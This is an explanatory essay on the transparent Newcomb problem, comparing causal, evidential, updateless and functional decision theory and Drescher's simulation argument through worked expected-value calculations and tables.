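# Why updateless and functional decision theory take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem

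## The problem with both boxes visible, and why the standard theories take both

The transparent Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which option an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent faces two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a very good predictor has already predicted the agent will choose. The agent may take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

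People disagree most about the case where Box B turns out to be full. Taking both boxes then pays $1,001,000, while taking only Box B pays $1,000,000, so the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, recommend taking both. Two newer theories recommend taking only Box B, even though the agent can see the money in both boxes. They are updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai, and functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

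### The opaque original

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which describes a being whose prediction of the agent's choice is "almost certainly" correct. In the original version, the agent can see $1,000 in Box A but can't see inside Box B. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in Box B if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. The agent chooses after the predictor has left. Here the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), and dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

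Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the act that gives the best expected outcome when it conditions on doing that act and on what it now knows. In symbols, the agent picks the act a that maximises E[V | O = x, A = a], where V is the value of the outcome, O is what the agent has observed and A is its act. In the opaque problem there is nothing relevant to observe, so only the act matters:

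- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An EDT agent therefore one-boxes.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best causal effects, given what it now knows. It maximises E[V | O = x, do(A = a)]. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to a, updates everything the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. The agent's choice cannot cause the predictor to have filled the box, so Box B has the same probability p of being full on either act. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent two-boxes.

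Both arguments have attracted plenty of people. Nozick went through readers' letters in 1974 in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column, and found that 89 of the first 148 favoured taking only Box B and 37 favoured taking both. (Five proposed some way of cheating.)

### Letting the agent see into Box B

The idea of a visible Box B is nearly as old as the problem. In the same column, Nozick considered a version in which the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week, though the agent still cannot see inside. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, let the agent learn the contents. As Greene (2018) quotes them in *Success-First Decision Theories*, their subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to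 take the thousand dollars as well. Although the box is opaque, the agent knows what it held before making the one choice that remains, and Greene counts this as the transparent problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the variant to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) instead. Gibbard and Harper clearly have priority for a version with known contents. Drescher's version is the one that the FDT literature took up, and Drescher also defends leaving the $1,000. (Older philosophy can mislead a reader searching for the term: Greene notes that David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent, and not that the agent can see into the boxes.)

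The rule for filling Box B needs more care once the agent can see inside. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, describes a predictor that simulates the agent seeing what appears to be a million dollars in Box B. The predictor fills the real Box B if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. Stated without the simulation, this is the conditional prediction rule, under which the predictor fills Box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full.

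In the opaque problem, the predictor can follow a plainer rule, "fill Box B if the agent will one-box". The transparent problem's rule adds "on seeing it full" because a visible Box B reveals the prediction, and an agent can let its choice depend on what it sees. Suppose an agent two-boxes on seeing a full Box B and one-boxes on seeing an empty one. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes both, so the predictor should have left it empty. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes only Box B, so the predictor should have filled it. Even a perfect predictor cannot follow the plainer rule with this agent. Arbital's online reference entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* gives this agent as the reason why the plainer rule cannot work for every agent.

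An agent with the opposite habits, one-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one, causes a milder difficulty. The predictor is then correct whether it fills the box or leaves it empty, so the plain rule does not determine which it does. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies, and the two prediction rules apply to them as follows.

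| Act on a full Box B | Act on an empty Box B | Plain rule | Conditional prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Fill | Fill |
| One-box | Two-box | Either move is correct | Fill |
| Two-box | One-box | Neither move is correct | Leave empty |
| Two-box | Two-box | Leave empty | Leave empty |

The conditional rule gives exactly one answer in each row because it depends only on the first column. What the agent would do with an empty Box B doesn't affect the prediction, so an agent who finds it empty gains nothing by leaving Box A behind, and CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking the $1,000.

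The agent's choice should also depend only on the contents of the boxes. Arbital describes an agent who resolves to one-box at the end of the day if and only if the stock market has risen. For that agent, a full Box B is a forecast of the market, which could easily be worth more than the million. Nozick partly addressed this in the opaque problem by having the predictor leave Box B empty whenever it expects the agent to choose by some random event.

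### Why the predictor can be wrong

With a perfect predictor, a full Box B would prove that the agent is going to one-box, so an agent who sees the full box and considers taking both is considering something the rules make impossible. EDT could not assign that option a value, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. In his talk, Drescher accepts this consequence and reasons about what would be so if the agent did what, by hypothesis, it cannot do. Most presentations avoid the complication by making the predictor fallible. Arbital's predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand, or is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. With 99% accuracy, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full Box B has a 1% chance of seeing one, so two-boxing in front of a full box is unlikely but possible.

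Under the conditional rule, the predictor's accuracy can be checked only when Box B is full. Someone who finds the box empty may protest that they would certainly have one-boxed had it been full, and nothing in the game can show whether they are right. Arbital's version includes people who make this complaint, and adds that they are probably mistaken about themselves, given how accurate the predictor is in the cases that anyone can check.

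### The two calculations with Box B full

Suppose now that the agent looks and sees $1,000,000 in Box B. Under EDT the agent conditions on that observation before comparing acts. The probability that Box B is full is then 1 if the agent one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes, and the predictor's 99% accuracy drops out of the sum:

- One-boxing: E[V | O = full, A = one-box] = $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: E[V | O = full, A = two-box] = $1,001,000.

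CDT gives the same two figures. The act still has no effect on the contents of Box B, as in the opaque problem, and the unknown probability p is now 1. Yudkowsky and Soares do both calculations and get two-boxing each time. They note that the EDT result requires that the agent not already be certain it will one-box, since otherwise it would again be conditioning on an event of probability zero.

CDT recommends two-boxing, as it did in the opaque problem, while EDT switches from one-boxing to two-boxing. When Box B is opaque, the agent's act is evidence about what is inside. The probability of a million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, and that difference is worth far more than $1,000. Once the agent has seen the million, its act provides no further evidence about the contents. If it imagines taking both boxes, it should conclude that the predictor has made one of its rare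 mistakes, not that the money in front of it is missing. Acts and contents are still correlated across the whole population of players, but EDT by definition evaluates the act given what this agent knows, which now includes the contents of the box.

So EDT and CDT both two-box in the transparent problem. According to Arbital, this is the problem's main significance, because people often suppose that the two theories split all such problems between them, with EDT as the theory for anyone impressed by how well one-boxers do. Someone who wants to one-box in both versions can use neither theory.

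### The case for taking both, and what it costs

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that two-boxing is the most common view of the transparent problem. The argument for it is considerably stronger than in the original problem, where Box B is opaque. Many of Nozick's correspondents objected that an agent may compare the acts separately for a full box and an empty box only if the probabilities of those states do not vary with the act. In the original problem they do vary. The objection no longer applies when the agent can see that Box B is full, because only that state remains and it has probability 1 on either act.

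The philosopher David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, diagnosed the original dispute differently. His *Why Ain'cha Rich?* argues that one-boxers are persuaded by conditionals about what will happen, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded by conditionals about what would happen, such as that the agent would be $1,000 worse off if it left Box A behind. When the agent can see that Box B is full, the first kind of conditional also favours two-boxing, because the agent will be a millionaire if it takes one box and will have $1,000 more if it takes both. The second kind still favours two-boxing on Lewis's ordinary reading of "would", which does not revise the past.

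Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) illustrates the two-boxer's reasoning in the opaque problem by giving the boxes glass backs and seating the chooser's wife behind them. She can see what is in both boxes and, whatever the contents, wants her husband to take both. A one-boxer can reply that the husband has to decide on his own information, not hers. The one-boxer can't give that reply in the transparent problem, because the agent sees the contents too.

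The problem can also be posed without boxes. Greene discusses a version by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist offers the agent a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist deposited $1,000,000 in the agent's bank account if he expected the agent to refuse the bill. In Greene's transparent version, he also tells the agent whether he made the deposit. If he did, the million is already in the account, and refusing the bill adds nothing to it. The agent knows everything relevant, and taking the bill pays $1,000 more than refusing it. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who would still refuse "insane".

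Agents who reason this way rarely see a full Box B. The predictor forecasts what an agent would do on seeing Box B full, and it is right 99 times in 100. Of a hundred agents who would take both boxes, about ninety-nine therefore find Box B empty and get $1,000, while the remaining one gets $1,001,000. The comparison between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 is correct, but these agents almost never face that choice. This is true of EDT agents as well as CDT agents, so the taunt that Lewis heard from one-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?", now applies to both. Both can also give Lewis's reply, that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational.

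EDT faces a further awkwardness because its followers do well when they cannot see into Box B. An EDT agent who knew in advance that it would play would expect $990,000 from the opaque version and $11,000 from the transparent one, so it would pay up to $979,000 to have the predictor set up the opaque game instead. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as an agent paying for a blindfold.

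## How updateless and functional decision theory reach one-boxing

An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold because it conditions on what it sees in Box B. Updateless and functional decision theory both leave out this conditioning. Their agents still look, and can act differently depending on whether the box is full or empty, but they rank their options by the probabilities they held before looking. The two theories differ mainly in how the agent works out what would follow from each option.

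### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and an input string X, which records all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output string Y, its decision. Dai treats the physical universe as a program P that calls S as a subroutine. Choosing Y determines what P receives wherever it calls S on X, so the algorithm works out how P would run under each possible output and returns the one that leads to the run it prefers.

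P may also contain another subroutine that always gives the same output as S, such as a perfect predictor's model of the agent. Choosing S's output then also determines that subroutine's output. Dai calls this a logical consequence of the choice, and it requires no signal from the agent to the predictor. Since no real algorithm could trace every consequence, Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for how P would run.

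Dai's algorithm never conditions on X. An ordinary Bayesian who observes X gives probability zero to every world that X rules out, and rescales the rest. Dai's algorithm uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It can ignore a program that never calls S on X and does not otherwise depend on the choice, because that program runs the same way whatever the algorithm returns. But it must still consider a world where the agent never observes X if somebody in that world has predicted how the agent would respond to X.

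Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it expects the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is perfect. An agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent who would refuse has $100 either way. UDT therefore recommends paying, even to an agent who has already seen the coin land heads.

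UDT still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the algorithm must give the probability of red before each draw, earning a logarithmic score. After one red ball, its best output is 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would give. Updating and not updating lead to the same answer here because nobody is predicting the algorithm's responses, so its output after one sequence of draws doesn't affect its score after another.

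### Running the transparent problem

A program for the transparent problem in Dai's style might look like this:

```
def P(predictor):
    forecast = S("full")
    if predictor == "wrong":
        forecast = other_act(forecast)
    if forecast == "one-box":
        box_B = 1000000
        act = S("full")
    else:
        box_B = 0
        act = S("empty")
    if act == "two-box":
        return box_B + 1000
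    return box_B
```

The predictor is right with probability 0.99 and wrong with probability 0.01. Suppose S returns "one-box" on "full" and "two-box" on "empty". If the predictor is right, it forecasts one-boxing and fills Box B, so the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If it is wrong, it leaves Box B empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

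If S instead outputs "two-box" on "full", a correct predictor leaves Box B empty and the program calls S("empty"). The average payoff is $11,000, the same as an EDT agent expects.

An algorithm that receives the input "full" therefore compares $990,010 with $11,000 and returns "one-box". The sum includes the runs with an empty Box B because every run of P begins by calling S("full"), even when the agent never sees a full box. An ordinary Bayesian who saw the million would drop those runs and compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes the agent as maximising "unconditional expected utility".

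### Choosing a whole policy

Dai revised the theory in 2010. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both versions as formulas. In the original, an algorithm that receives X returns the output Y that maximises the sum, over outcomes E, of M(X, Y, E) U(E). U(E) is the value of the outcome, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm returns Y on X. The revised algorithm first chooses a policy f, the one that maximises

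Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm adopts f. Only then does it look at its input, and it returns whatever f prescribes for that input.

The original was changed because it could fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from what a simulated copy would choose after seeing the other side of the coin. An agent that picks each output separately can choose $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same, while an agent that compares whole policies always chooses $20.

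At 99% accuracy, the four possible policies are worth the following amounts:

| Act on a full Box B | Act on an empty Box B | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

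The revision makes no difference to what the agent does with a full box. Even the worse of the two policies that one-box on a full box beats the better of the other two by $979,000. An algorithm that chooses only its output on "full" will therefore one-box, whatever it believes about its output on "empty". (The original version could conceivably go wrong over the empty box. If its mathematical intuition tied the two outputs together, leaving Box A behind might look like the price of the million.)

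The best policy takes Box A when Box B is empty, which is worth $10 on average. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT does slightly better here than in the opaque problem, where the same agent expects $990,000. The agent can see when the predictor has wrongly left Box B empty, and take the $1,000 it would have left behind if Box B were opaque.

This part of the advice depends on the conditional prediction rule. *Coherent Care*, another LessWrong post, discusses a version in which the predictor fills Box B for agents who would leave the $1,000 even if they saw that Box B was empty. In that version, UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when Box B is empty, which is much harder to accept.

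The predictor does not have to be nearly as good as 99%. If its accuracy is p, the best policy is worth p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and always two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000. The two are equal when

1,000 + 999,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p,

so p = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.025%. Below that accuracy, UDT also recommends taking both boxes. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times larger than the sum the agent gives up, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss makes one-boxing the better policy.

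### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares also arrive at one-boxing, by modifying causal decision theory (CDT). Like a CDT agent, their agent sets one variable and works out the consequences, but it sets the output of its decision function rather than its act.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. The systems don't need a shared history. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on different sides of the universe, the displays would still agree.

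Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else.

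The predictor and the agent are roughly like two calculators doing the same calculation. To forecast the agent's choice, the predictor must represent how the agent decides, perhaps in a mental model or a page of notes. If the representation is accurate, the forecast and the choice depend on the same function. Errors in the representation weaken this dependence but don't eliminate it, just as one calculator's display would still be a useful guide to the other's if one of them occasionally made mistakes.

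### The FDT calculation

Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function when it observes x. The CDT and FDT agents then maximise different quantities:

- CDT: E[V | O = x, do(A = a)]
- FDT: E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

A CDT agent conditions on the observation x and sets a physical act. An FDT agent instead sets the output of a function, and it uses x only to pick out which output it is setting. It also needs a graph showing what depends on each output, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat this graph as an input to the theory, alongside the agent's probabilities.

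For the transparent problem, the graph has separate nodes for F(full) and F(empty). The prediction depends on F(full) and on whether the predictor is accurate this time. The prediction determines whether Box B is full, and therefore what the agent sees. F(full) controls the agent's act if it sees a full box, and F(empty) does if it sees an empty one, so the agent intervenes on the node that matches what it sees. The calculation does not hold the contents of Box B fixed.

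Let q be the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. Setting F(full) to "one-box" gives a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of an empty Box B, so the expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q. Setting F(full) to "two-box" gives a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of an empty box, so the expected payoff is $10,010 + $990q. (The paper has "$110,00" where it should have $10,010.) With q = 1 these payoffs are $990,010 and $11,000, and with q = 0 they are $990,000 and $10,010, the same four figures that UDT assigns to the four policies. One-boxing on seeing a full box has the higher expected payoff for any q.

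The paper's displayed expression for this calculation includes the condition OBS = full, meaning that the agent has observed a full box. This looks like a slip, because Yudkowsky and Soares's general formula has no such condition, their arithmetic doesn't use one, and they say in the same passage that the FDT agent does not respond to observations by conditioning. The condition would also change the result. If the agent set F(full) to "two-box" and then kept only the cases with a full box, the remaining cases would be exactly those in which the predictor had erred. Two-boxing would then be worth $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for one-boxing, and FDT would agree with CDT.

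When the agent sees that Box B is full and imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a Box B that is probably empty, though it still believes the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the agent's beliefs from the hypothetical scenarios it builds to compare options, which they liken to notes on scratch paper. The agent believes that if its function returned "two-box" on "full", the predictor would very probably have forecast that and left the box empty. It doesn't believe that its choice will send anything back in time to the predictor.

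Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, as Dai's revised theory does. They leave it out of their main explanation because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

### An agent that updates and still one-boxes

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. A decision theory can adopt either change without the other.

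*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents an earlier theory in which the agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation and chooses the output under which the universe goes best. In its original form, the theory also lets the agent update on what it has seen. According to Arbital, such an agent still takes only Box B when it sees that the box is full, because it concludes that the box would have been empty if its algorithm had returned "take both".

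Pearl's standard recipe for counterfactuals gives one way for an agent to update on seeing a full box and then suppose that the box is empty. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether its output for "full" is "one-box" or "two-box". On seeing the full box, it becomes 99% confident that the predictor has predicted it correctly. It keeps that conclusion about the predictor, sets its output to "two-box", and recalculates everything that depends on the output, including the contents of Box B. The box is then empty with probability 0.99, and one-boxing is better by the same margin as before.

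On this reconstruction, updating can still lead an agent to two-box. An agent that began 99.5% sure that it would two-box would take a full box as a sign that the predictor had probably erred. Its confidence in the predictor's accuracy would drop to about 33%, well below the break-even point, so it would two-box. An FDT agent avoids this because it keeps its estimate of the accuracy at 99% whatever it sees.

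An agent that drops the update but keeps CDT's view of consequences still two-boxes. Suppose it chooses a policy after the predictor has left, judging each policy only by its causal effects and without conditioning on what it sees in the boxes. It assigns the same probability to a full Box B under all four policies, so it concludes that always two-boxing is best.

| What changes with the choice the agent imagines | Agent conditions on the full box | Agent does not condition |
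|---|---|---|
| Whatever the choice causes | Two-box (CDT) | Two-box |
| Whatever the choice is evidence for | Two-box (EDT) | One-box (roughly UDT) |
| Whatever depends on the decision function | One-box (timeless decision theory, unless already nearly sure of two-boxing) | One-box (FDT) |

According to Arbital, timeless decision theory, which updates on observations, does not get the highest score on every problem of this kind, and counterfactual mugging shows why. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives probability zero to the tails branch, where the reward is. In the transparent problem, an updating agent considers the other branch again when it imagines a different output, because the prediction depends on its output. The coin flip does not depend on the agent's output, so after updating on heads, the agent considers only the request for $100.

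### Imagining the impossible

FDT's calculation raises a problem that CDT's does not. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function returns "one-box" on "full", it does so necessarily. Supposing that it returns "two-box" is therefore supposing something impossible (a counterpossible), like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

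Yudkowsky and Soares first considered an operator that would take any logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which the sentence is true. They could not define one, so they gave the agent a dependence graph and reused Pearl's "do" operator. This requires a way to construct the graph. Pearl has explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the transparent problem, FDT recommends one-boxing only if the graph has an arrow from F(full) to the prediction. Without that arrow, it recommends two-boxing. The arrow is easy to draw here because the problem specifies a predictor that is good at forecasting this very choice. FDT gives no procedure for finding the arrow when the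 problem doesn't specify the dependence.

Mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures whose truth they don't know, even though a false conjecture is necessarily false. This offers some reassurance that agents can reason about counterpossibles, which are conditionals with impossible premises. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, about what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's output were different, and people handle that sort of question fairly well in daily life. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that any deterministic agent has to imagine impossible worlds in order to choose, since only one of its decisions can happen. The timeless agent at least doesn't know, while deliberating, which worlds are impossible.

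The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether the agent needs to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who two-boxes in this problem, which is an ordinary contingent supposition because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They argue that because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, the agent would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which is again a counterpossible supposition. It isn't clear that this answers Schwarz, because his supposition is about what kind of agent the predictor was facing and doesn't change any function's output.

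UDT has its own version of the problem in the mathematical intuition that supplies M(f, E). LessWrong's entry quotes Soares as recalling that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs for counterpossibles and hopes instead for something closer to EDT. In that approach, the agent would condition on its output using probabilities for logical facts it has not yet worked out. Dai listed how to handle this logical uncertainty as an open problem in 2009, and the entry describes it as not yet properly formalised.

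## The argument that the observer may be inside the predictor's simulation

Updateless and functional decision theory both need an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave a different output, and neither has a finished one. Another argument for leaving the $1,000 relies only on ordinary causation. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in front of a full Box B, an agent who sees a million dollars may be the simulated one, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. This possibility gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box.

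Gary Drescher gives this argument in *Good and Real*, but the book's case for one-boxing rests mainly on a different one.

### Drescher's two arguments

Drescher's main argument is that a choice can be a means to something it does not cause. Drescher's 2009 talk introduces the idea with a raised hand in a deterministic universe. A past state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If Drescher would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, raising the hand now is enough. Raising it doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but the past state had P if and only if the hand goes up. Drescher thinks keeping the hand down because the past is fixed would be fatalism. In a deterministic universe the hand's position is just as fixed, and that is no reason to stop choosing it.

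The same reasoning applies to the boxes. If the agent would take only Box B on seeing it full, then when the predictor examined the world, it was already in a state that leads to that choice, and the predictor filled the box. The agent leaves the $1,000 for the sake of the million it can already see. According to Tom Clark's 2006 review, *Good and Real*, Drescher calls this link a "subjunctive means-end relation".

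A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog (*Good and Real*, 2009) agreed with Drescher's conclusions but could not see why the relation between one-boxing and the money in the box should count as more than a correlation unless it is causal. The reviewer preferred to say that one-boxing causes the money to be there. Drescher's talk leaves this objection open because he concedes that a convincing case would require a theory of what "would be" so if the agent acted differently, and he offers only test cases that such a theory should get right.

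In a footnote to the book's discussion of the transparent problem, Drescher offers the simulation argument as another way to justify one-boxing. You should act partly for your causal influence on the simulation, because "for all you know, you might be the simulated you". The footnote then seems to limit the argument. Suppose the real agent simply assumes that it is real. The assumption is true, even if unjustified, so nothing false follows from it. If it implied that two-boxing pays more, then two-boxing really would pay more for that agent. Drescher concludes that one-boxing is the more lucrative choice only if the agent cannot infer otherwise by assuming that it is real. On that reading, one-boxing has to be right for an agent who knows it is not in a simulation, and only the main argument can show that.

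A causal decision theorist can resist this last step. One-boxing might be sensible for a real agent who can't tell that it is real, just as fire insurance is sensible for someone whose house will never burn down. But Drescher wanted the stronger conclusion. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) groups Drescher's book with Yudkowsky and Soares's work, among theories on which the agent's choice settles both the prediction and the act, and separates that group from the simulation argument.

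In the book's dual-simulation variant, the predictor runs two simulations instead of one, and a random event affects the outcome. The agent finds Box B empty and can deduce that the random event went against it. Drescher argues that it should still give up the $1,000, because an agent disposed to do so would have received the million had the event gone the other way. He compares the variant to counterfactual mugging and says that in both cases the agent should use the original odds of the coin toss, even after learning the result. This is close to Dai's refusal to update. The advice to take the $1,000 when Box B is empty holds only under the conditional prediction rule, so it does not conflict with Drescher's argument.

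### The calculation for a causal decision theorist

Suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation in which the agent sees a full Box B. If the simulated agent one-boxes, the predictor fills the real box. Let s be the agent's credence, on seeing the million, that it is the simulated agent. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several indistinguishable observers one is. Suppose also that the agent cares only about how much money the real agent gets, and that the real agent would one-box if Box B were full and take the $1,000 if it were empty.

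- If the agent is simulated, one-boxing causes the real agent to get $1,000,000 and two-boxing causes it to get $1,000. One-boxing is better by $999,000.
- If the agent is real, one-boxing is worse by $1,000.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when 999,000s > 1,000(1 − s), which simplifies to s > 1/1,000. At s = 1/2, one-boxing is better by $499,000. (For the opaque problem Cooper and colleagues get $499,500. In that version the real agent cannot see whether the simulation went well, so its own choice stays the same and the simulated choice is worth the full million.)

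The right value of s, the agent's credence that it is in the simulation, depends on its policy. If the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box, both the simulated agent and the real one see a million dollars, so s = 1/2 is reasonable. If it two-boxes when it sees a full box, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the real Box B empty. Only the simulated agent then sees a full box, so s should be 1.

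A confirmed two-boxer who sees the million should conclude that it is in the simulation and that the money is not real. One-boxing would then cause the real agent, another two-boxer, to get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. Under CDT, the two-boxer should therefore switch to one-boxing, and once it has switched, it has no reason to switch back.

The possibility of being simulated also lets EDT assign a value to two-boxing in front of a full box, which it otherwise could not do against a perfect predictor. If the predictor works by simulation, a simulated agent can make that choice. Conditional on two-boxing, the agent is simulated and the real agent gets $1,000. Conditional on one-boxing, the real agent gets $1,000,000, so EDT also one-boxes. If the predictor is perfect and simulates nobody, EDT still cannot assign a value to two-boxing in front of a full box.

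A small error rate has little effect on the argument. Suppose the predictor reverses the simulation's result 1% of the time. In a hundred games with two-boxers, a hundred simulated agents and about one real agent see a full box, so a two-boxer who sees the million should be about 99% confident that it is simulated. The break-even credence rises only from 0.00100 to about 0.00102.

Dawn Drescher (not Gary Drescher) compared several ways of running the simulations in *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2022). In one, the predictor simulates the agent twice, once with a full Box B and once with an empty one, and Dawn Drescher puts the credence in being simulated at 2/3. That figure is correct before the agent looks, because two of the three observers are simulated. An agent who sees a full box can rule out being the simulation with the empty one, so for a one-boxer the credence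 drops to 1/2. The conclusion still holds, since 1/2 is five hundred times the break-even value.

The argument also covers some cases where the payoff depends on a coin toss. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, applies it to a counterfactual mugging in which the agent is asked for $100 and could have won $1,000,000 if the coin had landed the other way. If the predictor decides whether to award the prize by simulating the request, then an agent facing the request may be the simulated one, and paying would cause the real agent to get the prize. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of paying is $499,950 higher than that of refusing. Timeless decision theory refuses to pay after updating on the coin, so a causal decision theorist who suspects they may be simulated does better in this case.

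### When the argument recovers the best policy

There is no need to choose between rival theories of self-locating belief when the predictor always runs one simulation, but the choice matters more when the number of simulations varies. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor for the opaque problem that tosses a coin. On heads it fills Box B at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and follows the result, which makes it 75% accurate. The agent's position resembles the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which Beauty wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must say how likely heads is. "Halfers" keep the credence in heads at 1/2 and so give probability 1/4 to being simulated. "Thirders" weight each possibility by how many copies of the agent it contains, and get 1/3. CDT one-boxes on either figure because the prize in Box B is so much larger than the one in the other box.

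Cooper and colleagues then ask when CDT, given suitable self-locating beliefs, permits the policy that is best from the prior perspective. They start from a result by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, who showed that a generalised form of thirding is enough when the agent's policy makes a difference only through exact copies of the agent. In Cooper and colleagues' basic model, the agent has one policy for all states, whatever it observes. The transparent problem fits this model if we fix in advance that the agent will take the $1,000 beside an empty box, so that it only has to choose what to do in front of a full one.

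One can often model dependences as if they came from copies, even though many don't. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, whose chance of cooperating is 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³ when Dorothea cooperates with probability p. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora also chooses twice, with no memory of the first occasion, so Dorothea should think there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and give probability 1/7 to being the real one. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists for certain polynomial dependences, and that simulations can approximate any continuous one.

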